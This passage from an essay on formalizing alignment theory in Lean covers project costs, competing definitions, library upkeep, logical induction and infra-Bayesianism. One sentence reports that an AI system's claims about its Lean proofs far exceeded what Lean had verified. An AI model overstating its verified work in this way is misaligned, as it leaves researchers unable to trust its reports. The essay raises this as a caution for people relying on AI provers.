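The de Finetti project is a useful comparison because one person led it and it needed a lot of probability theory that Mathlib lacked. *Formalization of three proofs of de Finetti's theorem* (Freer, 2026) reports about 43,500 lines and 667 theorems and lemmas, written in a little under three months with extensive use of Claude and GPT models. The total covers three different proofs, each of which required filling different gaps in Mathlib, so it overstates the work needed to prove the theorem once.

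| Project | Lines of Lean | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| FormalSLT | 20,080 | 60 merged changes in a run of about 62 hours |
| AI4SLT | About 30,000 | About 500 supervised hours |
| De Finetti's theorem | About 43,500 | Just under three months |
| Garg's library | About 650,000 | About a week of a top subscription's quota per paper |

Lines of code are a poor measure of what a project achieved. Two of Garg's papers have over 125,000 lines each, together nearly two-thirds of the code in the 11 complete ones, largely because their equilibria require measure theory. The Gale–Shapley paper has only 388 lines of its own because most of its material is now in the shared library. Garg also calls the code bloated and messier than a human version would be. The shared library has about 95,000 lines, 15% of the total, and more than half of it is probability.

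The computing was cheap for a research project. By 5 June, with 13 papers in the public library and about five more in progress, the agents had used 22.8 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. At OpenAI's listed prices, this would have cost $16,416, or about $900 per paper. The actual total would be somewhat higher because Garg often used a faster mode that costs about twice as much. A $200-a-month subscription, which Garg got free, reduces the cost to around $50 per paper. About two-thirds of the $16,416 was for rereading text that the model had already processed, and only an eighth was for new output, so better-organized agents could save a lot of money even if models did not improve.

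None of these figures includes a full human review. If a competent reader needed 15 minutes per entry, reviewing Garg's 283 unreviewed entries would take about 70 hours. That is well under the 500 hours that Zhang and colleagues spent supervising an older model, but the reviewer must know both the subject and Lean. Few people have that combination for a given alignment theory, so review could easily cost more than the computing.

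Learning Lean is less of an obstacle than it was. Shangtong Zhang began the work in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) with no knowledge of Lean, and took three months of part-time work, with help from language models, to prove that two standard reinforcement learning algorithms converge.

### Several libraries for one subject

As writing a library takes less work, people have less reason to agree on one. Besides the three learning-theory projects above, there are StatsMLlib (90 modules) and the Formal Learning Theory Kernel (21,522 lines). Several of these libraries cover the same theorems.

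The libraries' definitions do not always agree. The covering number of a set, for example, is the number of balls of a given radius needed to cover it. Sonoda and colleagues require the centres of the balls to lie in the set, while Zhang and colleagues allow them anywhere in the surrounding space. If the set consists of the points 0 and 1 on the number line and the radius is 0.6, the first definition gives two balls and the second gives one, centred at 0.5. A theorem about one number may therefore be false for the other, and anyone combining the libraries must first prove how the two numbers are related.

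The December 2024 post proposed avoiding this by getting alignment researchers to agree on definitions before strong provers arrived. The alternative is to let everyone write their own definitions and connect them later. The developer gasstationmanager has set up a registry of independent Lean projects along these lines, and concedes in *Updates* that it could get messy without common definitions, though AI systems might sort it out.

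### Keeping a library working

A finished Lean project keeps working with the versions of Lean and Mathlib it was written for, but both keep changing. Lean has a stable release about once a month, and Mathlib's contributors constantly rename, generalize and reorganize its contents. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) explains that code written for one version of Mathlib may therefore fail to compile with the next. To reduce the disruption, Mathlib keeps old names working for several months, with a warning that gives the new name.

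In *How close are we to semi-automated Mathlib bumping?*, Tao (2025) writes that updating a large project more than a month out of date is surprisingly painful, and warns of "Lean proof rot" when people stop maintaining a project. Michael Rothgang, who co-wrote *Growing Mathlib*, replied that a simple script could do about 80% of the work.

The Lean community tracks 19 projects that depend on Mathlib. In one 2026 snapshot, 12 of them could not compile with Mathlib's latest version, including Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures, which was 80 days behind. That collection consists mostly of open questions, so a question bank for alignment would also need upkeep, even though it would contain few proofs.

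A project can stay on an old version of Lean and Mathlib indefinitely, but then it becomes hard to combine with newer work. FormalSLT currently uses version 4.32.2, while AppliedModelingLib uses a preliminary release of 4.30. Anyone who wanted to use both in one theory would probably have to update AppliedModelingLib first.

AI agents are taking over much of this maintenance. Lean Pool keeps 406 projects, totaling 14.9 million lines, on the latest Mathlib. Tau Ceti, a library written entirely by AI systems under plans that humans control, checks for a new version of Mathlib every hour and has agents repair whatever breaks. A proposal called "merely true" would delete every file that fails to compile after an update and leave agents to restore it. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, the blogger thequantummilkman worries that large parts of the library would regularly vanish, and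 would rather replace each broken proof with `sorry` until someone repairs it.

Alignment researchers could hand over some of a theory's upkeep in this way. However, Lean Pool accepts only completed projects and does not allow `sorry`, so its maintainers would take the proved theorems, and the researchers would have to maintain the open questions themselves.

Repairing proofs is also the easier part to delegate, because the kernel checks every repair. But if an update changes a definition, a theorem can still compile and mean something slightly different, so someone has to read it again. Garg's dashboard flags human approvals that need renewing after the Lean form of a statement changes.

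## Logical induction: what a formalization would require

Logical induction is a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Its central definition has not changed since 2016, so changes to the theory are unlikely to force a rewrite of a Lean version written now. Nobody appears to have published a complete formalization, although one group has started to check results about the theory in Lean.

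Ordinary probability theory cannot describe this kind of uncertainty, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is, because any statement implies a true one. Anyone who obeys the rule must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2, even without having calculated it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces the rule with a weaker one that a reasoner with limited computing time can follow.

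### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 40 cents means a probability of 40%. The definition has four parts.

A deductive process is a program that produces a finite list of sentences each day, keeping every sentence from earlier lists. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

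A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one per day. Each list gives every sentence a rational price between 0 and 1.

A trader has a strategy for each day, which sets how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell. The number of shares may depend on all prices up to and including that day's, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price cannot make an order jump. The trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out the strategy for day n in a number of steps polynomial in n.

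Exploitation means making unlimited gains at limited risk. Garrabrant and colleagues call a labelling of sentences as true or false a world on day n if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything on that day's list true. In each world, the net value of a trader's holdings is the value of its shares minus what it has paid. The trader exploits the market if these net values, taken over all days and each day's remaining worlds, have a lower limit but no upper limit.

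A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, and such a market is a logical inductor.

Suppose a market always prices a certain sentence at 0.4, and a proof appears on day 100. A trader buys one share every day.

| Day | Total paid | Net value if the sentence is false | Net value if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | $39.60 | −$39.60 | $59.40 |
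| 100 | $40.00 | No such world remains | $60.00 |
| 1,000 | $400.00 | No such world remains | $600.00 |

The trader never risks more than $39.60 and gains 60 cents every day forever, so this market is not a logical inductor. To become one, it would have to move the price towards $1. But a trader who bought a single share and stopped would make only 60 cents, which is not exploitation. A logical inductor can therefore misprice any particular sentence for a very long time.

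Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least one of the two is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least $10. This is why the definition assigns holdings a value in each remaining world instead of waiting for shares to pay out.

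Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from the criterion. Prices converge, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. If a fast program can write out a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long its proof is. The results also cover sentences about the market's own prices. If the nth sentence in such a sequence is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents, that price approaches 80 cents as n grows, so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side of 80 cents it will fall on.

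### Setting prices that no trader can beat

The 2016 paper also gives an algorithm that meets the criterion. The algorithm has to set prices while traders react to those prices, so it starts with the case of a single trader.

Suppose the trader's order at price p is 0.7 − p shares, where a negative number means selling. At a price of 0.7 the trader makes no trade, so it gains nothing. To find such prices in general, we can use a function that adds the number of shares the trader would buy to each sentence's current price and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. The prices of k sentences form a point in a k-dimensional cube, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that a continuous function from a cube to itself maps at least one point to itself. The function therefore leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost $0,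 so it cannot profit in any world.

Without continuity, there may be no fixed point. A trader who buys one share when the price is below 0.5 and sells one otherwise would send every price below 0.5 to 1 and every other price to 0, so no price would stay where it is.

The fixed point may not be rational, so the algorithm tries lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. The trader's total gain therefore stays below $1. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the search will end, but it isn't used to compute the prices.

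The algorithm combines all the traders into one so that it can deal with them at once. To list them, it pairs every program with every polynomial and stops the program after the number of steps the polynomial allows. It uses these cutoffs because no program can recognize all the programs that run in polynomial time. Every efficient trader appears somewhere in the list.

The algorithm gives each trader a budget before adding up their orders, because otherwise one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's gains. It scales down any order that could push a trader's losses past its budget in a remaining world. It includes the kth trader once for every whole-dollar budget b and multiplies that version's orders by 2^(−k−b). The combined losses are then at most the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b, which is $2. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could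 too, with smaller but still unlimited gains. But the algorithm sets each day's prices to keep the combined trader's gains below $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

### Five layers of definitions

A Lean version would have to build up the following material, roughly in this order.

| Layer | What it supplies | Where careful authors could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences of arithmetic | The things that have prices, and the worlds | Which logical rules a world must respect |
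| Provability | The daily list of theorems | Whether to limit proofs by characters, steps or something else |
| Polynomial-time computation | The efficient traders | How to measure the size of n, and on what machine |
| Continuous trading strategies | What a trader writes down | Which operations a strategy may use |
| Brouwer's fixed-point theorem | Proof that suitable prices exist | Whether to prove it in full or only an approximate version |

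Stating the criterion requires less than this. Its deductive process can be any computable list of sentences that only grows, so provability has to be formalized only for a logical inductor over a particular theory, such as Peano arithmetic. Brouwer's theorem is needed only to prove that a logical inductor exists.

Much of the logic is already in Lean. The *Foundation* library's page on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists first-order logic, arithmetic, incompleteness and provability logic among the areas its developers work on. FormalizedFormalLogic, the project that develops the library, lists a 2024 talk by Shogo Saito on formalizing both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems. The game-theory library of Duclaux and colleagues, which builds on Foundation, already defines proof length and expresses what a program does as a relation in arithmetic. Logical induction needs the second of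 these for sentences about the market's own prices. It would probably not need the longest part of the game-theory library, the bound on proof lengths for Löb's theorem, because a logical inductor learns a sequence of theorems however long their proofs are.

Proving that traders run in polynomial time looks like the hard part. To prove a property of logical inductors, one usually describes a trader that would exploit any market without that property. The trader has to be efficient, which a paper can justify in one line. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor never becomes certain of a sentence its axioms cannot prove, and in that proof they remark that a program can write out the trader's equations in about n³ log n steps. In Lean, which still has little support for complexity theory, someone would have to write the program and count its steps, and do the same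 for each new trader.

A Lean author could postpone the work of formalizing polynomial time. The construction uses the polynomial limit only to list the traders, and Garrabrant and colleagues point out that it would work equally well with linear-time traders. The author could therefore prove that, for any class of traders a program can list, there is a market that none of them can exploit. Theorems about properties such as convergence would then explicitly assume that the class includes the traders used in their proofs. This would produce a usable library early, but nobody could apply those theorems to the 2016 criterion until someone proved that the class of polynomial-time traders satisfies the assumption.

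### Choices that change the theorem

Some of these choices are harmless, but others would give a different theory under the same name.

A formalization could easily measure a trader's running time against the wrong quantity. Garrabrant and colleagues measure it against the day number n, but computer scientists usually measure it against the length of the input, and a million has only 20 binary digits. On day 1,000,000, a trader allowed n squared steps would get a trillion, while one allowed the square of the input's length would get 400. Reusing a general definition of polynomial time with numbers in binary would therefore rule out most of the intended traders, though the code would still compile. The published proof that prices converge would no longer work, because its trader writes out a formula that grows with every day that has passed.

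The definition of a world is similarly easy to get wrong. In the 2016 definition, a world has to respect "and", "or" and "not", but it may treat "every number has property P" as an indivisible statement unrelated to its instances. Using models of arithmetic instead, in which "every" has its usual meaning, might seem more natural to a logician, but it would make every theorem true in every world from the first day, before any proof appeared. The budgeting step would also require deciding which sentences can be true together in such a model, which no program can do.

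A strategy also needs to be defined as a formula rather than as any continuous function of the prices, even though Mathlib already has continuity. "Efficiently computable" refers to a program writing the strategy down, and a program can write down a formula but not an arbitrary function. The 2016 paper builds its formulas from prices and rational numbers using addition, multiplication, the larger of two values, and 1/max(1, x), which avoids division by zero. Garrabrant and colleagues call this list somewhat arbitrary, so two libraries could easily choose different lists, as the learning-theory libraries chose different definitions of covering numbers.

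A formalization must require computability explicitly, because Lean allows functions that no program can calculate. Without this requirement on the market, the main theorem would show only that suitable prices exist, not that an algorithm can compute them.

### A definition with tests already attached

These disagreements are about how to write the definition down, and the idea behind it has been stable. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presented the same criterion a year later, and researchers were still building on it in 2026. Logical induction is therefore a safer choice for early formalization than infra-Bayesianism, whose definitions are still changing.

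The published theorems would also help catch mistakes in the Lean definitions. For example, the paper gives both an informal sketch and a full proof of convergence, and a faithful Lean definition should reject the sketch and accept the full proof. In the sketch, a trader repeatedly buys a share when its price is low and sells it when the price is high. This trader breaks the rules by switching abruptly between buying and selling. A version that bought on every cheap day could also buy 10 shares and sell them, then 100, then 1,000, so its possible losses would have no limit. In the full proof, the trader changes its orders smoothly and never holds more than one share.

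Another test uses a market that prices every true sentence at 1 and every false one at 0. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the Lean definition should classify this market as exploitable. The sentence "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is then false and priced at 0, but Peano arithmetic cannot refute it. A trader can therefore collect a free share of it every day. Some world always remains in which the sentence is true, so after n days the shares are worth n dollars in that world and nothing in worlds where the sentence is false. The trader risks nothing and its possible gains have no upper limit, which counts as exploitation.

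The main reason to formalize logical induction is that people want to prove new results about logical inductors, and some are already using AI to do it. Re-proving the ten-year-old theorems would not make the theory more practical. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical, and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run.

The forum post *what comes with cheap math* describes two months of such work, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8. Its author and a collaborator, Anson Berns, use logical inductors to model both human progress and AI improvement, and ask when people could justifiably trust an AI system. The author had Claude check everything in Lean but had not yet read the Lean proofs or even the theorem statements. Questioning the AI about them had already exposed several big gaps between what it claimed and what Lean had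 verified. The author also warns that it is easy to fudge a result by adding assumptions. A shared definition that people had reviewed would leave readers with less to check, since each new theorem would refer to a criterion they already knew, though it would not prevent anyone from fudging a result this way.

### Questions for a prover

Trust between inductors would be a natural place to start. The 2016 paper proves that a logical inductor trusts its own future beliefs. Roughly, conditional on its later probability for φ being above p, its present probability for φ is at least about p. Suppose instead that there are two inductors, A representing a person and B an AI system. Conditional on B's probability for φ being above p, when is A's probability for φ at least about p? One candidate condition is that both use the same deductive process and that no trader can exploit B unless it can also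 exploit A.

If the formal statement treats "above p" as a sharp cutoff, the theorem is false even for one inductor. Let φ be the sentence "the inductor's later probability for φ will be below 0.5". Conditional on that probability being 0.5 or more, φ is false, so the inductor should give it a probability near zero. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the problem by using a condition that switches on gradually. If a question bank contained the sharp version, a prover would be trying to prove a false statement.

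"Logical Induction" also leaves open how computing time trades off against speed of learning. There is no computable limit on how many days a logical inductor needs to become confident of each theorem, because such a limit would let a program decide which sentences are provable. Limits could still exist for particular sequences of theorems. It is not known how fast the price of the nth theorem in such a sequence can approach $1 if the market may use only a given number of steps on day n. The running time of the 2016 algorithm is not well defined until someone fixes the order in which it lists traders and the order in which it tries prices. A Lean implementation would have to specify both orders.

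The paper's hardest open problem is logical counterfactuals, which is also an obstacle for functional decision theory. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, some elliptic curves would lack a property called modularity. A logical inductor probably assigns reasonable probabilities in such cases until the theorem is proved, as Fermat's was in 1994, but nobody has proved this. In the limit it assigns the false assumption a probability of zero, so the usual conditional probabilities give no guidance.

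A forum post, *counterfactual induction algorithm sketch fixpoint proof*, outlines a market that gives each sentence a separate price under each of a range of assumptions. The prices must satisfy four axioms, including a version of the law of excluded middle, and the post sketches a fixed-point argument that such prices exist. An AI prover could try to complete that argument or find a step that fails. A complete proof would show that the prices exist, but people would still have to judge whether they are good answers to "what if?" questions.

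## Infra-Bayesianism: the risk of fixing definitions too early

Infra-Bayesianism is Kosoy's theory of how an agent should form beliefs and make decisions when all of its detailed models of the world are wrong. It is central to the learning-theoretic agenda, and its basic definition has changed several times since 2020. That makes it a good test of the main objection to formalizing early, which is that people may build on the wrong definitions.

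### Beliefs for an agent with no true model

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each a probability, and updates these as evidence comes in. The usual guarantees assume that one of the hypotheses is true. That assumption can't hold for an agent in the real world, because the world contains the agent itself and perhaps other agents that are even more complex. Brittany Gelb calls such an environment non-realizable and considers it the most realistic setting in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, which opens Gelb's introduction to infra-Bayesianism. A Bayesian agent in this position can become confidently wrong, as Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*.

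Logical inductors also work without a true hypothesis, but they only make predictions. Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, wanted guarantees for agents that act. An agent that cannot learn the whole truth may still learn a property of it. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) gives the example that every other bit the agent sees is a 0, and represents this hypothesis by the set of all probability distributions with that property. The agent doesn't judge which distributions in the set are more likely, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. It chooses the action whose lowest expected payoff across the set is highest.

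Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.6. It can spend 35 cents on a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and another 35 cents on a ticket that pays $1 on tails.

| Purchase | Expected gain if the chance of heads is 0.3 | Expected gain if it is 0.6 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads ticket | −$0.05 | $0.25 | −$0.05 |
| Tails ticket | $0.35 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Both | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.30 |

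The expected gain changes linearly between 0.3 and 0.6, so checking the two ends is enough. For the same reason, the theory can require the set to be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. A mixture's expected gain lies between those of the members it combines, so adding mixtures never lowers the worst case.

A Bayesian who thought every chance in the range equally likely would use the average, 0.45, and buy the heads ticket alone for an expected gain of 10 cents. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses the heads ticket alone but buys it together with the tails ticket. The worst cases for the separate tickets add up to zero, while the worst case for the pair is a gain of 30 cents. Ordinary expectations always add up, and many proofs in probability theory depend on this, so a Lean library for infra-Bayesianism could not simply reuse them.

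### Why the 2020 definition has a constant

A set of distributions is enough for the coin, but it causes trouble when the agent learns something partway through. Kosoy and Appel illustrate this with a game in which the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss, then says "heads" or "tails". Either of two sets of rules may apply. Under COPY, the agent gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. Under REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for "heads".

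After tails, the agent should say "tails", because this helps under COPY and makes no difference under REVERSE HEADS. The table gives the expected reward over the whole game for each answer the agent could plan to give after heads.

| Plan after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent therefore plans to say "tails". Suppose the coin lands heads, and the agent considers only the rewards it can still get. Saying "heads" gets 1 under COPY and 0 under REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" gets 0 under COPY and 1 under REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

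To fix this, the agent has to remember what it would have gained if the coin had landed tails. The tails part contributes 0.5 to the expected reward under COPY and 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS. When the agent adds these constants to the expected rewards from the heads part, it recovers the numbers in the table and sticks to its plan.

The 2020 definition builds such constants into beliefs. A belief, or infradistribution, is a set of pairs (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ scales its total mass from 1 to λ, and b is a constant. In the simplified form that Aryal and colleagues use, a pair gives a payoff f the value

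λE_μ[f] + b,

and the agent goes by the lowest value in the set. When it observes something, it cuts the measure down to the outcomes that are still possible and adds the expected payoff of the others to b. It then rescales all the pairs together so that a payoff that is always 0 has the value 0 and one that is always 1 has the value 1. After heads in the game, COPY has λ = 1 and b = 0.5, while REVERSE HEADS has λ = 1 and b = 0. Saying "tails" is then worth at least 0.5, and saying "heads" may be worth nothing.

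Kosoy later pointed out that the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler had published an equivalent update rule in 1993. They represented a belief as a ranking of possible actions rather than as a set of pairs. So even in 2020, a formalizer could have started from either representation.

### Later definitions

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel treat the agent as part of the physical universe and ask which computations the universe is running. They use a different object, the homogeneous ultracontribution. On a finite set of outcomes, a contribution assigns each outcome a non-negative number, with the numbers summing to at most 1. A homogeneous ultracontribution is a non-empty, closed, convex set of contributions that also contains every contribution smaller than one of its members. The agent now tries to minimize a loss instead of maximizing a payoff, so it uses the highest expected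 loss in the set.

The constant is still there in disguise. Suppose the loss is 1 minus the payoff, and a contribution has a total mass of λ. Then

1 − expected loss = (1 − λ) + expected payoff,

so the missing mass, 1 − λ, does the work of b. Kosoy and Appel call the switch from payoffs to losses purely notational. Appel had written most of the proofs in the old form and found them fairly easy to convert.

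However, homogeneous ultracontributions correspond only to sets of pairs in which λ + b = 1. In the coin game, the pair for COPY after heads has λ + b = 1.5, and no homogeneous ultracontribution gives the same worst-case values as the agent's updated belief. A library that supported only the newer definition could not express this game, which motivated the older definition.

To keep the exposition simple, Gelb's introduction uses a simpler object, the credal set, which is a closed convex set of ordinary probability distributions, such as all those that give an event a probability from 0.3 to 0.6. Researchers in imprecise probability were using credal sets long before infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy and Appel have added a note to their 2020 post in which they call its notation obsolete and recommend Gelb's version to beginners.

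But credal sets leave out the constant. In 2026, Aryal and colleagues built the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for simple problems with finitely many outcomes. They went back to pairs and stressed that the theory is more than an application of credal sets. Their program stores only the corner points of each set, which works because the update, before rescaling, maps straight lines to straight lines and so creates no new corners.

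| Object | What the set contains | Why researchers use it |
|---|---|---|
| Infradistribution | Measures, each with a constant | Plans stay consistent after an observation |
| Homogeneous ultracontribution | Measures with a total mass of at most 1 | It suits losses and physicalism |
| Credal set | Probability distributions | It is easier to teach |
| Affine infradistribution | All probability distributions that satisfy some linear equations | It may allow efficient learning algorithms |

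Affine infradistributions are narrower still. For a coin, the only affine beliefs are an exact chance of heads and complete ignorance, which rules out "between 0.3 and 0.6". Kosoy has said it isn't clear which of these kinds of belief the theory needs. Physicalism seems to work better with the homogeneous kind and learning with the affine kind, and she did not know whether the two could be combined.

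### A logic in search of a model

Kosoy has also sketched an infra-Bayesian logic, in which a statement stands for a homogeneous ultracontribution. "And" takes the intersection of two sets, and "or" takes their union together with all mixtures. Such a logic would let an agent measure a hypothesis's complexity by the length of its description, and so prefer simple hypotheses as AIXI does.

The sketch requires every operation to be continuous, so that a small change in a belief never makes a conclusion jump. Intersection, which represents "and", is not continuous on credal sets, even for a coin. Suppose one belief puts the chance of heads between 0.3 and 0.6 and another puts it between 0.6 and 0.8. Their intersection contains exactly one distribution, but if the second range starts at 0.62 instead, the intersection is empty. The corresponding sets of contributions still overlap after this change,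 because both include a contribution of 0.6 for heads and 0.38 for tails. The greatest total mass in their intersection falls only from 1 to 0.98.

With infinitely many outcomes, "and" can be discontinuous for contributions too. Suppose one belief assigns certainty to a temperature of exactly 20 degrees and another to 20.001. The beliefs become arbitrarily close as the second temperature approaches 20, but until the temperatures are equal, the only contribution the two sets share is zero. Kosoy added a note to the sketch acknowledging that "and" is discontinuous except on finite sets. Restricting the logic to finite sets does not fix the problem for the full version, because that version also allows statements about statements, and even a coin has infinitely many homogeneous ultracontributions.

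A later project in SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, tried to repair the logic. It looked for a category (a collection of spaces and permitted maps between them) in which all the logic's operations exist and behave properly. It tried several candidates, but none worked, and the participants couldn't tell whether the obstacles were technical or a sign of something deeper. They were left with a more limited logic on finite sets, which could still describe all their examples of environments with hidden states.

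Someone could write the rules of the full logic in Lean today, but until a model is known, an AI prover would derive theorems about a structure that may not exist.

### A lemma that needs total mass 1

Changing from probability distributions to contributions would cause errors throughout a Lean library. Take the lemma that adding a constant c to every payoff raises the expected payoff by c. Leaving out the lines that set up the space of outcomes Ω, its statement in Lean looks like this:

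```
theorem add_const (μ : Measure Ω) [IsProbabilityMeasure μ]
    (f : Ω → ℝ) (hf : Integrable f μ) (c : ℝ) :
    ∫ x, (f x + c) ∂μ = (∫ x, f x ∂μ) + c
```

The integrals are expected values, and the assumption in square brackets is that μ has total mass 1. *Exchangeability*, the library with the proofs of de Finetti's theorem, uses the same assumption.

If someone deletes the assumption, the proof will fail, as it should, because the expected value of a constant is the constant times the total mass. Under a contribution with mass 0.5, adding c to every payoff adds only 0.5c to the expected value.

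The difference can change a decision. Suppose the worst contribution under plan A has a mass of 1 and an expected loss of 0.2, while the worst under plan B has a mass of 0.5 and an expected loss of 0.25. Plan A is better. Adding 0.2 to the loss of every outcome raises plan A's expected loss to 0.4 but plan B's only to 0.35, so plan B becomes better. With ordinary probabilities, adding the same amount to every loss never changes which plan is best. Proofs often use this fact to shift losses into a convenient range, and any proof that does so would need to be rechecked.

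Other results would need only small edits. If two loss functions never differ by more than ε, their expected values also differ by at most ε. Gelb uses this fact in a proof about credal sets and justifies it by saying that the total mass is 1, but a mass of at most 1 is enough. A library that assumed only what each proof needed would have fewer errors to fix.

Nobody appears to have published a Lean formalization of infra-Bayesianism. The closest code is probably *Lean Formalization of the Convex Powerdomain*, which describes programs that make both random and unspecified choices. It defines non-empty, closed, convex sets of probability distributions and a way to run one uncertain step after another. These sets must also be closed upwards in an order that suits programs, whereas homogeneous ultracontributions are closed downwards in theirs, so someone would have to work out how the two are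 related. The constants, the update rule and the theory of learning would be new work.

### How an early library could do harm

The most obvious risk is wasted work. The 2020 sequence began as a plan to collect Kosoy's scattered posts on "incomplete models" into one short article. When Appel and Kosoy worked through the details, the mathematics didn't really work. Kosoy then found a more general object, and the short article grew into a five-month project that produced a sequence of posts superseding all the earlier ones. Any Lean version of incomplete models would have become obsolete. People who had proved hundreds of lemmas about the old definition might also have been reluctant to give it up, which would have been worse than losing the code.

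A library can also fix an idea in place before its authors fully understand it. The 2020 theory handles Newcomb's problem with the Nirvana trick. In this problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone, and the agent may also take a second box containing $1,000. If the agent considers two environments, one for each prediction, taking only the closed box could yield nothing, while taking both yields at least $1,000. An agent that chooses by the worst case therefore takes both.

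The trick is a rule that gives the agent an infinite reward if it ever proves the prediction wrong. The worst case is then always an environment where the prediction is correct. Taking one box there yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so the agent takes one. Appel later wrote that the trick had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that follows naturally when the mathematics is done elegantly. In a Lean library written in 2020, every theorem about Newcomb's problem would have depended on the hack.

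AI provers add another risk, because they work on whatever people have stated precisely, as with the natural latents conjecture. A library of credal sets would make it easy to request bounds on how fast an agent learns, and provers would probably supply many. But the library would not help answer the main objection to infra-Bayesian physicalism, which concerns the monotonicity principle. Roughly, this principle requires that an agent's loss never increase when the universe runs more computations. It implies that the destruction of the universe is the worst possible outcome, though people can easily imagine worse ones. Kosoy admits she does not know how the framework could then model human preferences, and every solution she knows of requires accepting something philosophically strange. A prover could derive many consequences of the principle without helping anyone decide whether to keep it.

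Newcomers might also mistake a draft for the finished theory, especially if a machine has checked it. They already have to learn that the "belief functions" of the older posts are called "causal laws" in the newer ones. Kosoy and Appel could warn readers away from their old notation with a note at the top of a post. A library can carry such a note too, but an AI agent that imports one file from it may never see the note.

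### How much the replies answer

Defenders of early formalization can reply that Lean makes definitions easier to change. If someone deletes the assumption of total mass 1, Lean will flag the proofs that relied on it, even where people had forgotten the dependence. When a change is only notational, as with payoffs and losses, one can prove the conversion once and use it to transfer the old theorems. This is a good answer for proofs, but Lean can't flag a theorem that is still true and no longer worth having.

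A careful author could also choose definitions general enough to remain valid as the theory changes. All the versions of infra-Bayesianism assign a worst-case value to each payoff, if we count a loss as 1 minus a payoff. This value never falls when the payoffs rise, and the value of an average of two payoffs is at least the average of their values. Any theorem that follows from these two facts alone would still hold after every change since 2020. Such theorems would be rather weak, though, because they would not include an update rule, which is where the definitions differ most.

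Researchers are still revising even simple operations on credal sets. Suppose we toss a fair coin and the coin whose chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.6. The order of two unrelated tosses shouldn't affect the worst-case chance that they match, but under the standard definition it does. If the uncertain coin comes first, the chance of a match is 0.5, whatever that coin's chance of heads. If the fair coin comes first, the definition allows the uncertain coin's chance of heads to depend on the result. In the worst case, that chance is 0.3 after heads and 0.6 after tails, so the chance of a match is (0.3 + 0.4)/2 = 0.35. In July 2026, Liell-Cock and Staton's *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* proposed a definition that fixes this by giving each source of uncertainty a name. An author who had adopted the standard definition for its generality would now have a reason to change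 it.

The maintenance of other Lean libraries shows that AI agents can repair many of the broken proofs with little effort, so wasted work is a much weaker objection than it would have been in 2020. AI agents help less when a lemma has become false. They can restore it by adding an assumption, but someone has to decide whether the new lemma is still useful for understanding the agents that the theory describes.

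The best reply is that formalizing a definition often exposes its errors. Gelb's introduction described the set of deterministic policies as a subset of the tables that list an action for every possible history. A reader objected that a policy there gives actions only for histories that could occur under it, so two tables that differ only on histories that could not occur are the same policy. The set of policies is therefore a quotient of the set of tables, meaning that equivalent tables are grouped together. The point was conceded in a reply. Lean would not have accepted a policy with missing entries as a complete table, so Gelb would have had to settle the matter at the start.

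Lean would also have required a proof that "and" is continuous before accepting Kosoy's intended model of infra-Bayesian logic. But Kosoy noticed that problem without Lean, and the hard part was finding a replacement.

### The case of debate

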